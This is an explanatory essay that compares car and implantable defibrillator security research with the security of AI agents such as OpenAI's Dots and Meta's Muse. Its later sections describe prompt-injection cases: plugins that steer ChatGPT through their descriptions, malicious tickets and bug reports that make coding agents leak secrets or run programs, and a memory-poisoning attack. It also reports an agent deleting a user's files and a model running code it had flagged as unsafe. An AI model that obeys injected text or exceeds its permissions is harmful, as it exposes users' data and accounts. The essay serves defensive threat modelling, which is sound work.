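# What car and medical device security research teaches about securing AI agents

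## Cars, implants and AI agents: the systems being compared

Researchers in car and medical device security study how an outsider could take control of a vehicle, or of a device inside a patient's body, and what its maker could do about it. Two early projects became models for later work. Halperin, Heydt-Benjamin and colleagues (2008), in *Pacemakers and Implantable Cardiac Defibrillators*, showed that they could change the settings of a commercial heart implant by radio. Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues (2011), in *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces*, took control of a mass-produced sedan without touching it. Researchers, makers and regulators have since spent well over a decade working out how to find such flaws before a product ships, whom to tell about those that are missed, and how to give companies a reason to fix them.

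The same problems have now appeared in AI agents. An AI agent is a system in which a language model (a program trained on a very large body of text to produce text) chooses and carries out actions through tools, with permissions from a person or company. Agents already send email, spend money and run code for ordinary customers.

### Inside a connected car

A modern car contains dozens of small computers called electronic control units (ECUs). Different ECUs run the engine, brakes, airbags, locks, lights and radio. Checkoway and colleagues cite an estimate that a luxury car at the time had up to 70 ECUs and tens of millions of lines of code. Very little in the car worked without an ECU, the main exceptions being steering and the parking brake.

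The units constantly need information from each other. *Exploring Controller Area Networks* (Foster and Koscher, 2015) gives the example of a gear change, when the transmission's unit requests less torque from the engine's unit to smooth the shift and reduce clutch wear. If the airbags go off, their controller requests that the fuel pump shut down. A separate wire for every such pair of units would be heavy and expensive, so carmakers connect them to a shared network, the CAN (Controller Area Network) bus, which the German supplier Bosch began to develop in 1983.

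A CAN message consists mainly of an identifier, which usually marks the type of message, and up to eight bytes of data. Every unit on the bus can see every message. When two units start to transmit at the same moment, the message with the lower identifier goes through and the other unit stops, so designers can give urgent messages low identifiers. Any unit can send any message, and the units that receive it usually have no reliable way to check who sent it. This works well if the only faults are electrical noise and broken wires, which is what the designers of CAN prepared for.

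In one car that Koscher's team examined, the radio receives the car's speed from the braking system so that it can adjust its volume, and it imitates the clicking of the turn-signal relays. These are sensible reasons to connect a radio to the car's internal network, but the connection also lets an attacker who controls the radio send messages to other units. Many cars have several buses, joined by gateway units that pass on only selected messages, so how far an attacker can get from the radio depends on what the gateways let through.

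Outsiders can reach the bus through the diagnostic socket or the telematics unit. US law requires the socket, called the OBD-II port, which mechanics use to test and reprogram the control units. It typically connects directly to one or more of the main CAN buses. The telematics unit gives the car a two-way connection to the mobile phone network, so a caller can reach one particular car from practically any distance. The unit can call for help after a crash, and the maker's call centre can use it to read the state of the car and operate some of its functions, for example to track or disable a stolen vehicle.

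### An implanted defibrillator and its programmer

An implantable cardioverter defibrillator (ICD) monitors the heart from inside the body and can pace it or shock it. A patient's treatment may change over the years, so the device has a radio that lets a clinician adjust it without surgery. The clinician uses a programmer, an external device that reads and changes the implant's settings. The model that Halperin and colleagues examined reached the US market in 2003, includes pacemaker technology, and communicates with a nearby programmer at around 175 kHz. Halperin and colleagues explain in slides from 2009 that the radio link carries patient data and current settings. Anyone else whose messages the implant accepts can also change its behaviour.

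An implant is a far simpler system than a car, with one device, one radio link and one kind of legitimate communication partner. But it is hard to protect because security checks use computation and radio time, which drain a battery that only a surgeon can replace. Engineers therefore can't simply copy a laptop's defences.

### An AI agent, one step at a time

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a model that calls tools in a loop for a user. These tools are programs or services such as email, a browser, a payment account or a command line.

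OpenAI's Dots are a current consumer example. The company launched them in September 2026 and opened them to its Plus subscribers on 2 December. Each dot works on a separate computer in OpenAI's cloud, with a browser, and its user can link it to any of over 4,000 apps, according to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*. Among the uses in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* is a television that the user bought a few weeks ago and that now costs $300 less: the dot spots the new price, checks the store's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. In terms of the loop, the job goes roughly like this:

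1. The model reads text: what the user wants in general, a description of the available tools, and perhaps the receipt for the television.
2. It picks a tool and writes out a request, for example to open the store's policy page in the browser.
3. Ordinary software carries out the request under the user's permissions. If the store requires a login, the dot can sign in through ChatGPT's password manager or 1Password, as Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, reports.
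4. The contents of the page come back as more text. The model reads them together with everything that came before and picks the next tool, until the job is done or the next action needs the user's approval.

The last step is a security concern because the model receives both the user's instructions and the store's policy page as text. Prompt injection is text placed where an agent will read it, such as a web page or an email, that the agent treats as an instruction. On the store's page, it would be a sentence that the user didn't write but that changes what the dot does with the user's accounts.

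A control unit on a car's CAN bus can't determine whether a message came from the brakes or from a hijacked radio, and Christodorescu and colleagues note that the source of an instruction to an AI agent is likewise hard to establish. But a CAN message has a fixed meaning for a given car, so an engineer can in principle list the messages a radio has a legitimate reason to send, while nobody can write such a list for English sentences.

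OpenAI added a wallet in November that lets its agent pay without access to the user's card details, and every purchase requires a security check, according to *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (OpenAI, 2026). Meta's competing agent, Muse, launched in the US on 8 September. It can send email and book travel, and Meta says it can "open a browser, fill out forms, and negotiate" on users' behalf (Ortutay, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, 2026). Users can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period of time, according to *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (Axios, 2026).

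Agents also do damage without an attacker. Axios reports that Summer Yue, who works at Meta, said an agent called OpenClaw deleted her files after she gave it access to her email. That is a reliability problem, while security in the narrower sense concerns damage that people cause on purpose. The two overlap because both depend on how much the agent is allowed to do.

### The terms, applied to a CD player

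Security researchers use several terms that seem interchangeable but have different meanings. The CD player in a car from around 2011 is enough to show the differences.

A *vulnerability* is a specific weakness that an attacker can use. For example, a mistake in the code that reads music files might let an attacker take control of the CD player with a specially made file. Checkoway and colleagues found a weakness that allowed this in the car they studied.

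The *attack surface* is all the channels through which an attacker could get input into the system. In a car, these include the disc slot, USB socket, Bluetooth, keyless entry system, tyre pressure sensors, digital radio, diagnostic port and phone connection. A channel is part of the attack surface whether or not anyone has found a vulnerability reachable through it.

A *threat model* describes who might attack, what they can do, how they could reach the system and what they would gain. Checkoway and colleagues divided the attacker's abilities into technical and operational capabilities. They assumed an attacker who can get a car of the same model and has the skill to take its software apart, or the money to buy that knowledge, but can't guess a long encryption key. They also assumed that the attacker can't touch the target car and has to work through someone else, for instance by persuading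 the driver to play a disc. Members of the same team had earlier shown what an attacker could do once connected to a car's internal network, and critics replied that someone with that much access could just as well cut the brake lines. The team accepted this criticism as fair, and the disc attack is part of its response.

*Risk* also depends on how likely an attack is and how much harm it would do. The same flaw in the player could in theory help a terrorist disable the brakes of thousands of cars at once, or help a thief open the doors. Checkoway and colleagues called the terrorist scenario highly speculative and focused on theft and eavesdropping, which have familiar motives. They knew of no attacks outside the laboratory. So a vulnerability can be severe while the risk, for now, is small. Tadayoshi Kohno, a University of Washington computer scientist who worked on both the implant and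 car studies, made the same distinction in his talk *Experimental Computer Security Research*, saying that the danger to defibrillator patients was small at the time and that the device's benefits far outweighed it.

A *fix* removes a vulnerability, and a *mitigation* makes it harder to exploit or less harmful. Correcting the player's file-reading code is a fix. A gateway that sends the car's speed to the player but blocks everything the player sends to the brakes is a mitigation, because the bad code is still there and an attacker can still take over the player.

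By this usage, most of the protections around Dots and Muse are mitigations. If a web page hijacks a dot, the dot can't give away a card number it never had, but it may still ask to buy something. The user's approval is then the last barrier, and it's weaker than it looks. Meta's executives told Axios that people asked to approve every small action may start to approve by reflex, so Muse asks only about the more sensitive ones.

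### Why compare them, and how

Kevin Fu has already carried lessons from one of these fields to another. He worked on the 2008 implant study and later became the first acting director of medical device security at the US Food and Drug Administration. In 2025 he gave a talk to vehicle security researchers titled *What Vehicle Security Can Learn from Medical Device Security*. He based the comparison on shared features: long product lifecycles, real-time embedded software, radio communication, complex supply chains and safety.

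Most of that list doesn't fit agents. They have no long product lifecycle so far (Dots are about two months old), and radio isn't relevant to them. The case for including them has to rest on a more general similarity. In all three fields, companies gave software power over the physical or financial world before they had much experience with people who would abuse it. This is clearly true of cars. Bosch's engineers presented CAN in 1986, and the first comprehensive experimental analysis of a car's security came out in 2010. It's less true of agents. OpenAI built its wallet with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, which have fought fraud for decades, and the companies that make agents know about prompt injection. Inexperience is probably more common among the makers of the thousands of connected apps and websites, many of whom designed for human users, and among the customers who grant agents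 permissions.

The most obvious objection to the comparison is that an agent is neither a fixed program nor a single product. Christodorescu and colleagues argue the first point by contrasting agents with phone apps. An app's developer builds it for a set of tasks and chooses its permissions, and an analyst can read the code to see whether it needs them. An agent has only a request in ordinary language, and the request changes. In their example, a user asks an agent to comment on one item in GitLab, a website where programmers track their work, and then asks for a summary of the same item. To comment, the agent needs to write in one box and should have access to nothing else in the account. To summarise the item, it doesn't need to write anything. No developer could have set those limits in advance. The same prompt can also produce different behaviour on different occasions, so a test that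 an agent passes today gives only a probability that it will pass tomorrow.

The "single product" half of the objection seems much weaker, because a car isn't a single product either. The telematics unit that Checkoway and colleagues broke into used modem software from another company, Airbiquity, and one of the flaws was at the boundary between that software and the code around it. Drivers also plug in devices that the carmaker never saw, such as the dongles that insurers use to track driving. Foster and Koscher describe attacks on a popular type of dongle that gave access to the car's internal network. An agent with 4,000 possible app connections is an extreme case of a problem that carmakers already have.

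This objection is too general to show which practices carry over, so it makes sense to ask what each practice achieved in cars or implants, which condition made it work, and whether that condition holds for agents. A practice *transfers* if the condition holds for agents.

The whole field is built on buying the product and examining it. According to Kohno, the car researchers bought two 2009 sedans and kept one in Seattle and the other in San Diego. This let them study a real car in detail without the maker's permission. It worked because they had the complete system and its software stayed the same while they studied it. Neither condition holds very well for a dot. The model and the dot's computer are in OpenAI's cloud, where a customer can observe how they behave but can't take them apart, and the company can change them at any time. An outside researcher can still learn a lot by giving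 a dot things to read, but the results apply to the version that was running that week.

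## Who could attack, and from where: what the car and implant studies found

### One defibrillator on a bench

Halperin and eight co-authors, including the cardiologist William Maisel, tested one model of defibrillator, the Medtronic Maximo. They worked within several centimetres of the device, which was on a bench and not in a patient. They used the programmer that clinicians use, an oscilloscope (which displays electrical signals) and a software radio (a general-purpose radio controlled by a computer). With this equipment they worked out part of the protocol for the messages that the implant and the programmer exchange, which was all they needed.

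They considered three kinds of attacker, who differ mainly in equipment.

An attacker with a real programmer, the device clinicians use to adjust an implant, needs the least technical skill. Neither the programmer nor the implant checked whether the user was a clinician, so anyone who got hold of a programmer could read the patient's name, diagnosis and history, change the settings, and switch off treatments the patient might need to survive.

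Another attacker uses ordinary radio equipment to listen while a clinician's programmer communicates with the implant, but can't change anything. The implant sent its data unencrypted, so this attacker could learn that someone had an implant, which model it was, who the patient was, and what the heart was doing at that moment.

The most skilled attacker also transmits, using the software radio in place of a programmer. Halperin and colleagues could do much the same things this way as with the real programmer, including changing settings and turning off therapies. They also made the device deliver the kind of shock cardiologists use in hospital to deliberately set off a dangerous heart rhythm and check that the implant can stop it. They had evidence that an attacker could run down the implant's battery by keeping its radio busy.

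The researchers assumed throughout that the implant itself tries to follow its protocol as specified, so their results don't cover a device that someone altered at the factory. This assumption is reasonable for an implant but harder to make for an AI agent, which may do something its owner didn't want even without an attacker.

The team also tested only one model from one maker, outside a body, and didn't try to extend the range. An attacker who has to hold an antenna almost against the patient's chest isn't very frightening, since someone that close has simpler ways to do harm. But makers were already moving to a radio band that lets equipment reach an implant from several metres away. The team didn't attack a device over that band, so the experiments don't show how much the longer range would help an attacker.

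### Keeping attackers out and ambulance crews in

The natural remedy is to make the implant refuse any programmer that can't prove it belongs to the patient's clinic, but for a patient who collapses in another country, this is probably more dangerous than any hacker. Staff at the nearest emergency department would need to read the device, and they may need to change its settings or switch it off within minutes. They would have a programmer but not the key that the implant requires.

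Giving every hospital the same key doesn't help much, because thousands of programmers would contain it and an attacker would need to extract it from only one. Halperin and colleagues proposed a scheme in which every programmer holds a master key and uses it to calculate each implant's separate key. They noted that the master key would need specially protected hardware. The scheme makes the attacker's job harder but doesn't remove the conflict.

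The other two proposals rely on the patient. All three draw power from the incoming radio signal, so a stranger can't use them to drain the implant's battery by repeatedly trying to connect.

One defense was a small circuit with a buzzer that sounds when someone tries to communicate with the implant. The team tested it about a centimetre deep in a bag of bacon and ground beef, as a stand-in for a human chest, and could hear it. The buzzer doesn't block anyone, so an ambulance crew can still access the implant. This defense depends on attackers having to be close, so that a patient who hears the buzzer on a bus can step away from the person in the next seat.

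The alert won't always protect patients. A sleeping or unconscious patient can't step away, and one with poor hearing may not notice the buzzer. If it often goes off for harmless reasons, patients will learn to ignore it, much as Meta's executives worry that users will approve an agent's actions by reflex.

The remaining proposal was to send a key through the patient's body as sound. The implant vibrates, a microphone held against the skin picks up the key, and the patient can feel it happening. This works better in an emergency than a password does, because an ambulance crew can get the key by putting a microphone on the patient's chest, which a stranger across the room can't do. Access then depends on being close to the patient, which seems about right for a device whose legitimate users are nearly always at the bedside.

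In the same year Tamara Denning, Fu and Kohno suggested another approach, a wearable device called a Cloaker. While the patient wears it, the implant ignores unknown programmers. Emergency staff can take it off, and the implant then accepts any programmer. The weakness is that a patient who forgets the Cloaker has no protection, and an attacker who could block its signal would get the same access as the ambulance crew.

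Nobody had built any of these ideas into a working defibrillator at that point. The alert and the key exchange ran on separate prototype hardware, so the experiments support little beyond the claim that such hardware can work on harvested power.

### What a laptop on the car's network could do

In 2010 Karl Koscher and colleagues at the University of Washington and the University of California, San Diego published *Experimental Security Analysis of a Modern Automobile*. They connected a laptop to the diagnostic sockets of two sedans and sent messages onto the cars' internal networks. They tested parts on a bench, then the whole car on jack stands, and finally the moving car on the runway of a disused airport.

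The researchers could control nearly everything they tried. They falsified the speedometer and fuel gauge, sounded the horn, turned off the lights, and stopped the engine. On the runway, they braked the car suddenly against the driver's wishes. They also kept the brakes released even when the driver pressed the pedal. In one demonstration, they displayed a 60-second countdown on the dashboard, then shut off the engine and locked the doors.

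Under the relevant industry standard, control units should reject a command to stop communicating when acting on it would be unsafe, such as when the car is moving, but several units in this car accepted it at speed.

The critics' objection about cutting the brake lines applies to all of these results, because someone first had to plug a laptop into the car. The 2010 work weakens the objection, though, by showing that a software attack can be harder to notice and trace. Koscher and colleagues placed code in the telematics unit that could act later and then erase itself after a crash, whereas a cut brake line leaves evidence and tends to reveal itself the first time the driver brakes. These advantages only matter to an attacker who already has access to the car, and the 2010 experiments didn't address whether anyone could get in from outside.

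### Getting in without touching the car

The car in the 2011 study was a moderately priced sedan with fewer than 30 control units. The maker had produced between 100,000 and 200,000 of these sedans in that model year. The team told industry and government what it had found, and the published paper doesn't name the maker.

Checkoway and colleagues organised their work around the difference between *technical* and *operational* capabilities. Technical capabilities cover what an attacker knows and can build, including taking apart the software, finding a flaw and preparing an input that uses it. Operational capabilities are the means of delivering that input to a particular victim's car. An attacker does the technical work once, at home, on a car of the same model, and can take months over it. Only the operational part happens near the victim or has to be repeated for each one. Different people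 can do the two parts. The team imagined a thief who stops stealing cars and sells other thieves a service that finds and unlocks them.

They sorted the ways of delivering an input into three ranges of access.

With *indirect physical access*, the attacker prepares something that someone else connects to the car, such as a disc, a USB stick, a music player, or the equipment that mechanics plug into the diagnostic socket. The team also listed the charging cables of electric cars.

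*Short-range wireless access* requires a transmitter between 5 and 300 metres from the car, depending on the channel. These channels include Bluetooth, remote keys, tyre pressure sensors and WiFi.

*Long-range wireless access* works from more than a kilometre away. Some channels, such as satellite and digital radio, are broadcasts that any car can receive. Others reach one chosen car, and the most important of these is the telematics unit's phone connection.

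In each range the team found at least one way to take over the car, and they rated the results in a table with four columns. "Visible to user" records whether the driver or mechanic could notice the break-in. "Scale" is a rough estimate of how many cars the attack could reach. "Full control" means control of the network that the hijacked unit sits on, and through it every other unit. "Cost" is the effort of developing the attack. In simplified form:

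| Entry point | Visible to user | Scale | Full control | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnostic socket, connected directly (2010 work) | Yes | Small | Yes | Low |
| Disc that replaces the player's software | Yes | Small | Yes | Medium |
| Disc with a doctored song | Yes, as a faulty player | Medium | Yes | Medium to high |
| Mechanic's diagnostic device, over the workshop network | No | Small | Yes | Low |
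| Same device, infected with code that spreads | No | Viral | Yes | Low |
| Bluetooth, through the driver's own infected phone | No | Large | Yes | Low to medium |
| Bluetooth, from the attacker's equipment nearby | No | Small | Yes | Low to medium |
| Phone call to the telematics unit | No | Large | Yes | Medium to high |

The "full control" column, which looks the most alarming, is partly a product of the method. The team had decided to pursue only attacks that gave complete control, so every row was bound to have a "yes".

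The attack with the widest reach was also among the easiest, and it started outside the car. Mechanics use a device about the size of a paperback to connect a workshop computer to a car's diagnostic socket. The device the team studied accepted commands from anything on the same network and worked with every current model from that carmaker. If an attacker infected it, it could infect each car it serviced and other devices of the same kind. The attack by phone call was the most dramatic result and got much of the later attention, but it took far more skill.

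The team also asked what an attacker would do after getting in. They had two hijacked cars, more than 1,000 miles apart, respond at the same moment to a single command, which for safety only made the audio systems chime. They tracked a car's position and recorded conversations in its cabin. They also carried out most of a theft, in which a remote attacker unlocked the doors, started the engine and disabled the anti-theft system, and an unskilled accomplice drove the car forwards and backwards. They stopped there because they didn't want to break the steering lock. Someone with a pair of pliers could do none of this, so these results answer the brake-line objection much better than the 2010 results could.

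This study also covered only one model, and the team said it couldn't judge how far the attacks would carry over to the maker's other models. The cost ratings are the estimates of an unusually skilled team. The team also excluded attackers who run their own mobile phone equipment and didn't test the maker's servers, and both exclusions turned out to matter.

### Flaws where two organisations' code met

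Checkoway and colleagues noticed that virtually all the flaws they found were at the boundaries between code from different organisations.

The phone connection is the clearest case. Airbiquity supplied the modem software as a finished component, and the team found no flaw in it. It could handle longer messages than the surrounding code was prepared for. Each piece was reasonable on its own, but whoever wrote the surrounding code apparently didn't know what the modem allowed. Similarly, the Bluetooth flaw came from custom code that carelessly called a widely used software library. In the mechanic's device, the problem was in scripts that joined the supplier's own configuration system to standard Linux tools. The disc that replaced the player's software used an old update function that the carmaker probably didn't know was still there.

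Ordinary testing has trouble catching this kind of flaw. Carmakers bought many units as finished parts built to a specification, and often couldn't see the source code. A supplier tests its unit against the specification, so its tests miss any assumption that nobody wrote down, and a carmaker without the source code can't find it by reading the code.

"Virtually all" may overstate a little how many of the flaws were at boundaries between companies. The team's examples leave out the doctored song, which used a mistake in the player's own file-reading code, and the errors in how the telematics unit checked a caller's identity. Neither flaw has an obvious connection to such a boundary. The team also doesn't compare the share of flaws at boundaries with the share of the car's code there. A fair reading is that boundaries were a common source of serious flaws in this car, and that the maker's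 way of buying software gives a plausible reason to expect the same elsewhere.

### Why one hijacked unit was enough

The sedan had several CAN buses, but at the time carmakers often separated buses mainly for bandwidth and ease of integration, and not necessarily for security. In 2010, Koscher and colleagues assumed that the engine and brakes were on one bus so that a hacked radio couldn't reach them, but people in the industry later corrected them.

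An attacker could easily cross from one of the car's buses to another. The car's functions needed the buses to exchange information, so a few units were connected to more than one bus, and the telematics unit was connected to all of them. These units also accepted new software over the network, because mechanics updated them that way. An attacker who controlled any unit, even the CD player, could therefore change the software on one of these units, reach the next bus, and eventually take over the whole car.

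The team recommended that a unit on two buses accept new software only from the bus less exposed to the outside. This wouldn't stop every attack, but the radio would no longer be a route to the brakes by default. Cutting the connections between the buses isn't realistic, as the team said, because too many features depend on them.

Their other advice was less specific to cars. They were surprised by how many of the car's interfaces responded to unknown devices. The Bluetooth system answered requests from such devices even when the driver hadn't put it into pairing mode. If it had ignored them, an attacker with nearby equipment couldn't have exploited the underlying flaw, although an infected phone that the driver had already paired still could have.

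### What testers have found since

The biggest doubt about the 2010 and 2011 results was that they came from a single model. That doubt lasted until the summer of 2015, when Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of another maker's car, a Jeep Cherokee, over the mobile network. Foster and Koscher call the attack highly publicised. Again, the attackers got from a unit with an outside connection to the units that control the car's driving.

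IOActive, a security firm that tests vehicles and components for clients, has the longest record of trends. Its first report drew on assessments since 2013. According to a summary in the trade magazine ITS International, half of the flaws in the report could have let an attacker take control of a vehicle, and 71% were easy to exploit.

The next report, *Commonalities in Vehicle Vulnerabilities 2018 Remix* (Hammond and Culliss, 2018), used more than 6,000 hours of testing from 2016 and 2017. The share of flaws with critical impact had fallen by 15 percentage points, which Hammond and Culliss attributed to better security awareness and to designs that limit each program's privileges.

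In one worked example, which is hypothetical but based on real findings, Hammond and Culliss describe a music file on a USB stick that lets an attacker run code on the car's media unit, much as the doctored song did in 2011. They multiply a score for impact by a score for likelihood, each from 1 to 5. The bug gets 3 for impact, because the media program has few privileges and no direct access to critical systems, and 3 for likelihood. The total is 9 out of 25, a medium risk. The bug is much the same as the one in 2011, but the design around it has improved.

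Part of the improvement had reversed by 2022. Beaumont (2023), in *Commonalities in Vehicle Vulnerabilities*, found fewer critical- or high-impact flaws over the decade but a net increase in overall risk. The largest growth was in web-related flaws, up 11%, and flaws introduced through suppliers' components, up 9%. The share of flaws that are easy to fix also rose by 17% between 2018 and 2022, after falling in the previous period. She blames new technology and how the industry manages suppliers, and writes that the industry is "building better" but maintaining its systems unevenly.

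IOActive publishes proportions, not counts, so these reports don't show whether cars have more or fewer flaws than before. The sample is also limited to companies that chose to pay for a test. With few exceptions, Beaumont leaves out the makers' servers, general-purpose mobile apps and web interfaces because they aren't specific to cars.

For *Towards Understanding and Characterizing Vulnerabilities in Intelligent Connected Vehicles through Real-World Exploits*, Wang, Ning and colleagues (2026) collected 890 reports of flaws and confirmed 649 of them on real vehicles. Most came from eight competitions in China between January 2023 and April 2024, involving 48 vehicles from 19 makers, including BMW, Tesla and Audi. The makers' cloud platforms accounted for 37.8% of the flaws and the infotainment systems for 32.0%. The most common type, at 36.4%, was an authorisation failure, in which a system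 let someone do something they had no right to do.

The competition rules closely matched the 2011 threat model. Each team had about two weeks of legitimate access to one car and its app, but no technical documents. It then had to repeat the attack on another car of the same model to which it had no access. The organisers paid out more than $340,000 in bounties, or a little over $500 per confirmed flaw, which gives some idea of how cheap such findings have become.

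These percentages show where contestants found flaws, and contestants look where they expect to succeed. Someone who knows how to test websites can test a carmaker's cloud platform without learning anything about control units. So the percentages could well overstate the cloud's share of all flaws. However, a Swedish university study also found many flaws outside the car, tracing more than a third of connected-car software flaws to external apps, websites and cloud services, according to McRae (2026), in *Your car's smartest features are opening doors for hackers*.

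Cloud flaws can also let an attacker target many cars at once. In 2011 an attacker had to reach cars one at a time, by phone call, disc or infected workshop device. A carmaker's server has permission to send commands to all its cars. Wang and colleagues recount that in September 2024 researchers found they could control Kia cars remotely with only the licence plate number.

On 7 November 2026 Sam Curry and Shubham Shah published an attack on the customer accounts of two large carmakers that let them unlock doors and start engines remotely. Both carmakers managed customer logins with ForgeRock, a bought-in identity platform, and had left an administration page reachable from the internet, as Jornal 24 Horas reported in *Pesquisadores exploram falha para destravar e dar partida em carros à distância* (2026). As with the modem in 2011, the boundary problem lay in how the carmakers had set up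 a supplier's product. The researchers tried the attack only on their own cars or with the owners' consent, in the United States and Australia. Tom's Hardware's *All net-connected vehicles from two major automakers allowed hackers to remotely unlock* reports that the flaw affected every internet-connected vehicle from the two makers, and that they have since repaired it.

Attackers can still use the older channels too. In 2011 Checkoway and colleagues listed tyre pressure sensors as a short-range channel, but used them only to send signals to a car they had already hijacked. Antipov (2026) reports in *Кто-то ещё управляет вашей Tesla* that by October 2026 attackers could get into a Tesla through the same kind of sensor, with two cheap devices and about 90 seconds of driving. Researchers have also studied attackers with their own mobile phone equipment, whom the 2011 team set aside. Bitsikas,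 Veara and Ranganathan (2025) found in *Security Analysis of LTE Connectivity in Connected Cars* that a false base station could hijack the phone connection of a Tesla Model 3 or Cybertruck, and that an attacker could send messages to the car without the driver noticing. They didn't report control of the brakes or engine, so their result is weaker than the 2011 attack by phone call.

The brake-line objection still influences how analysts rate risks. They often assume that an attack on a car's diagnostic functions needs someone at the diagnostic socket, so they rate it as unlikely. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025), a paper on threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), reports tests on two cars in which flaws in network-facing parts made those functions reachable remotely. The overall route was the same in both cars, but each needed a different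 attack, so an analyst who copied the result from one car to the other would have got the details wrong.

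## Threat models for AI agents before release

### ChatGPT plugins, examined like a car

Kohno and Franziska Roesner, another member of the car team, later examined ChatGPT in much the same way. In March 2023 OpenAI had introduced plugins, which let ChatGPT use other companies' services, for example to search for flights. *LLM Platform Security* (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, 2023) described how plugin developers, users and OpenAI could harm one another.

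The team first listed what each party controls. A developer writes the plugin's description, runs the plugin on its own server and can change it later. OpenAI reviews plugins, and ChatGPT picks which one to call. Users install plugins, link accounts and type requests. The team then treated every party as a possible attacker. They collected known attacks from research on websites, phones and household devices, and used attack trees to look for new ones. An attack tree is a diagram with the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of achieving it branching out below. The resulting taxonomy groups attacks by who attacks whom and for what purpose.

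To check the taxonomy against real products, the researchers read the description of each of the 268 plugins in OpenAI's store on 6 June 2023, along with the list of data it asked for. They installed and used the ones that looked capable of an attack. They revised the taxonomy when a supposed attack proved impossible or they found a new one.

The team found 37 plugins that could manipulate users, 35 that could harvest users' data, 27 that could hijack an account on another service, and 6 that could take over the ChatGPT session. A plugin could be counted even if its developer meant no harm. For example, one plugin turned conversations into PDF files, so it had to receive the whole conversation, including any passwords in it. The team did not carry out any attacks, whereas the car researchers took over a real car.

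In the most instructive cases, plugins changed ChatGPT's behavior through written instructions, without exploiting a bug. The travel company Expedia wrote in its plugin's description that ChatGPT should always use the plugin for travel questions. In a test with two rival travel plugins also installed, ChatGPT sent travel questions to Expedia without asking the user which plugin to use. Another plugin, for people who sell on Amazon, included an instruction to reply only in English. ChatGPT then answered in English for the rest of the session, even to a user who wrote in Urdu and never called the plugin.

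OpenAI thanked the team but replied that the issues posed no security risk to its platform. The team answered that users and plugins were at risk too. At least part of this disagreement is about whose losses count, which has to be settled early in a threat model.

OpenAI has since replaced plugins with Actions, which have a similar structure and which people build into GPTs, their customised versions of ChatGPT. The individual findings are therefore out of date, but outside companies still describe many of the tools that agents use to the model in English, and the model still decides what to do with the descriptions.

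### Do flaws gather where the parts meet?

The car studies also give a tester with limited time some specific advice, which is to look first at the boundaries between code from different organisations. The argument for doing the same with agents has four steps:

1. An agent joins parts that different organisations wrote.
2. In cars, serious flaws gathered where such parts met.
3. Whatever caused that pattern in cars is also present in agents.
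4. So whoever examines an agent before release should begin with the joins.

AI agents combine parts from many organisations. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of thirty experts in Valencia in March 2026. According to the report, a single agent may combine a base model, the software that runs it in a loop, plugins, a search system, stored memories about the user, and other agents, all supplied by various contributors.

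The evidence about cars is weaker because it comes mainly from one sedan, although later flaws in suppliers' components and customer-login systems support the same conclusion.

Unwritten assumptions, the likely cause of the security flaws in cars, seem to be an even greater problem for agents. The specification that connects a tool to a model is often a paragraph of English, which leaves a lot unstated. For example, the plugin arrangement had no written rule that a travel company's description should apply only when the user had asked for that company.

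Real attacks can be used to test the conclusion. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), whose authors include Earlence Fernandes and Somesh Jha, analyses eleven of them, mostly on commercial products. It is a later, shorter version of the paper by Christodorescu and colleagues and covers the same attacks.

In about five of the eleven, the flaw lay in how things made by different organisations worked together. The closest match to the car is an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The agent asked for approval before running most commands that could send data out, but it ran one common network-testing command without asking, and an attacker could use a side effect of that command to leak passwords. Another example is Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. A malicious ticket in Jira, a website for tracking work, could make Cursor leak secrets from a programmer's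 computer if the programmer had turned off approvals.

In the other six, one company had made both the agent and the feature the attack used. OpenAI built both ChatGPT's Mac app and its memory. A web page could plant an instruction in that memory that sent the user's later conversations to an attacker. Devin, another programming agent, had a tool for putting its test pages online, and a malicious website could make Devin use it to publish its entire file system.

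Sorting the attacks this way takes some judgement, but if it is roughly right, the rule from car security research would have led a tester to only about half of the eleven. The rule would cover all eleven if every outside web page or email counted as another organisation's part, but then it would not exclude anything.

In all eleven attacks, text from outside reached something that could act. The paper's table of violated principles shows a similar pattern. Information went somewhere it shouldn't have in all eleven, and the agent had more permissions than the task needed in six. The sample is narrow, though, because ten of the attacks come from a single researcher, Johann Rehberger, and partly reflect what he was looking for.

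IBM security researchers found a pattern closer to the one in the car. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes two tests they carried out on proprietary agents in 2025.

One agent helped programmers fix bugs on GitHub, a site where people share and discuss code. The owner of a project attached a label to a bug report, and the agent read the report and proposed a repair. The team's threat model included an attacker who could read the project and write bug reports but change nothing. That was enough to corrupt the proposed repairs and to run programs on the machine that hosted the agent. The attack relied on several mismatches:

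- GitHub hides some kinds of text when it displays a bug report, but the agent received the raw version. A project owner could approve a report without seeing the instructions in it.
- The developers had drawn up a list of harmless commands that the agent could run. Some of the standard utilities on the list have little-known features that start other programs.
- The agent ran on cloud systems that the company had used for ordinary applications. Their monitoring didn't flag the attack, because the agent's actions came from a trusted internal service and not from an outside address.

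As with the car's modem, somebody in each case relied on a part they hadn't written and that did more than they knew.

IBM also tested a platform on which customers build their own agents. Its developers had imposed few restrictions because they expected customers to add safeguards before launch. The testers got control of the environment where the agents ran and found data there from earlier sessions. At one point the model identified some code as potentially unsafe and ran it anyway.

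The points where components meet are a good place to start a threat model for an agent, but a list of them has to include old system utilities, differences between what a person sees and what the model reads, and assumptions about what the customer will do. A list of suppliers would miss most of these.

### A threat model of one OpenClaw agent

Several organisations publish catalogues of threats to AI systems, but these cover kinds of attack in general, so the owner of a particular agent still has to work out which ones matter and which to fix first. OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, issued a guide to threats against agents in February 2025 and a top ten for agentic applications that December. MITRE, a US research organisation, keeps a database of attack techniques called ATLAS. The US standards agency NIST has a risk profile for generative AI.

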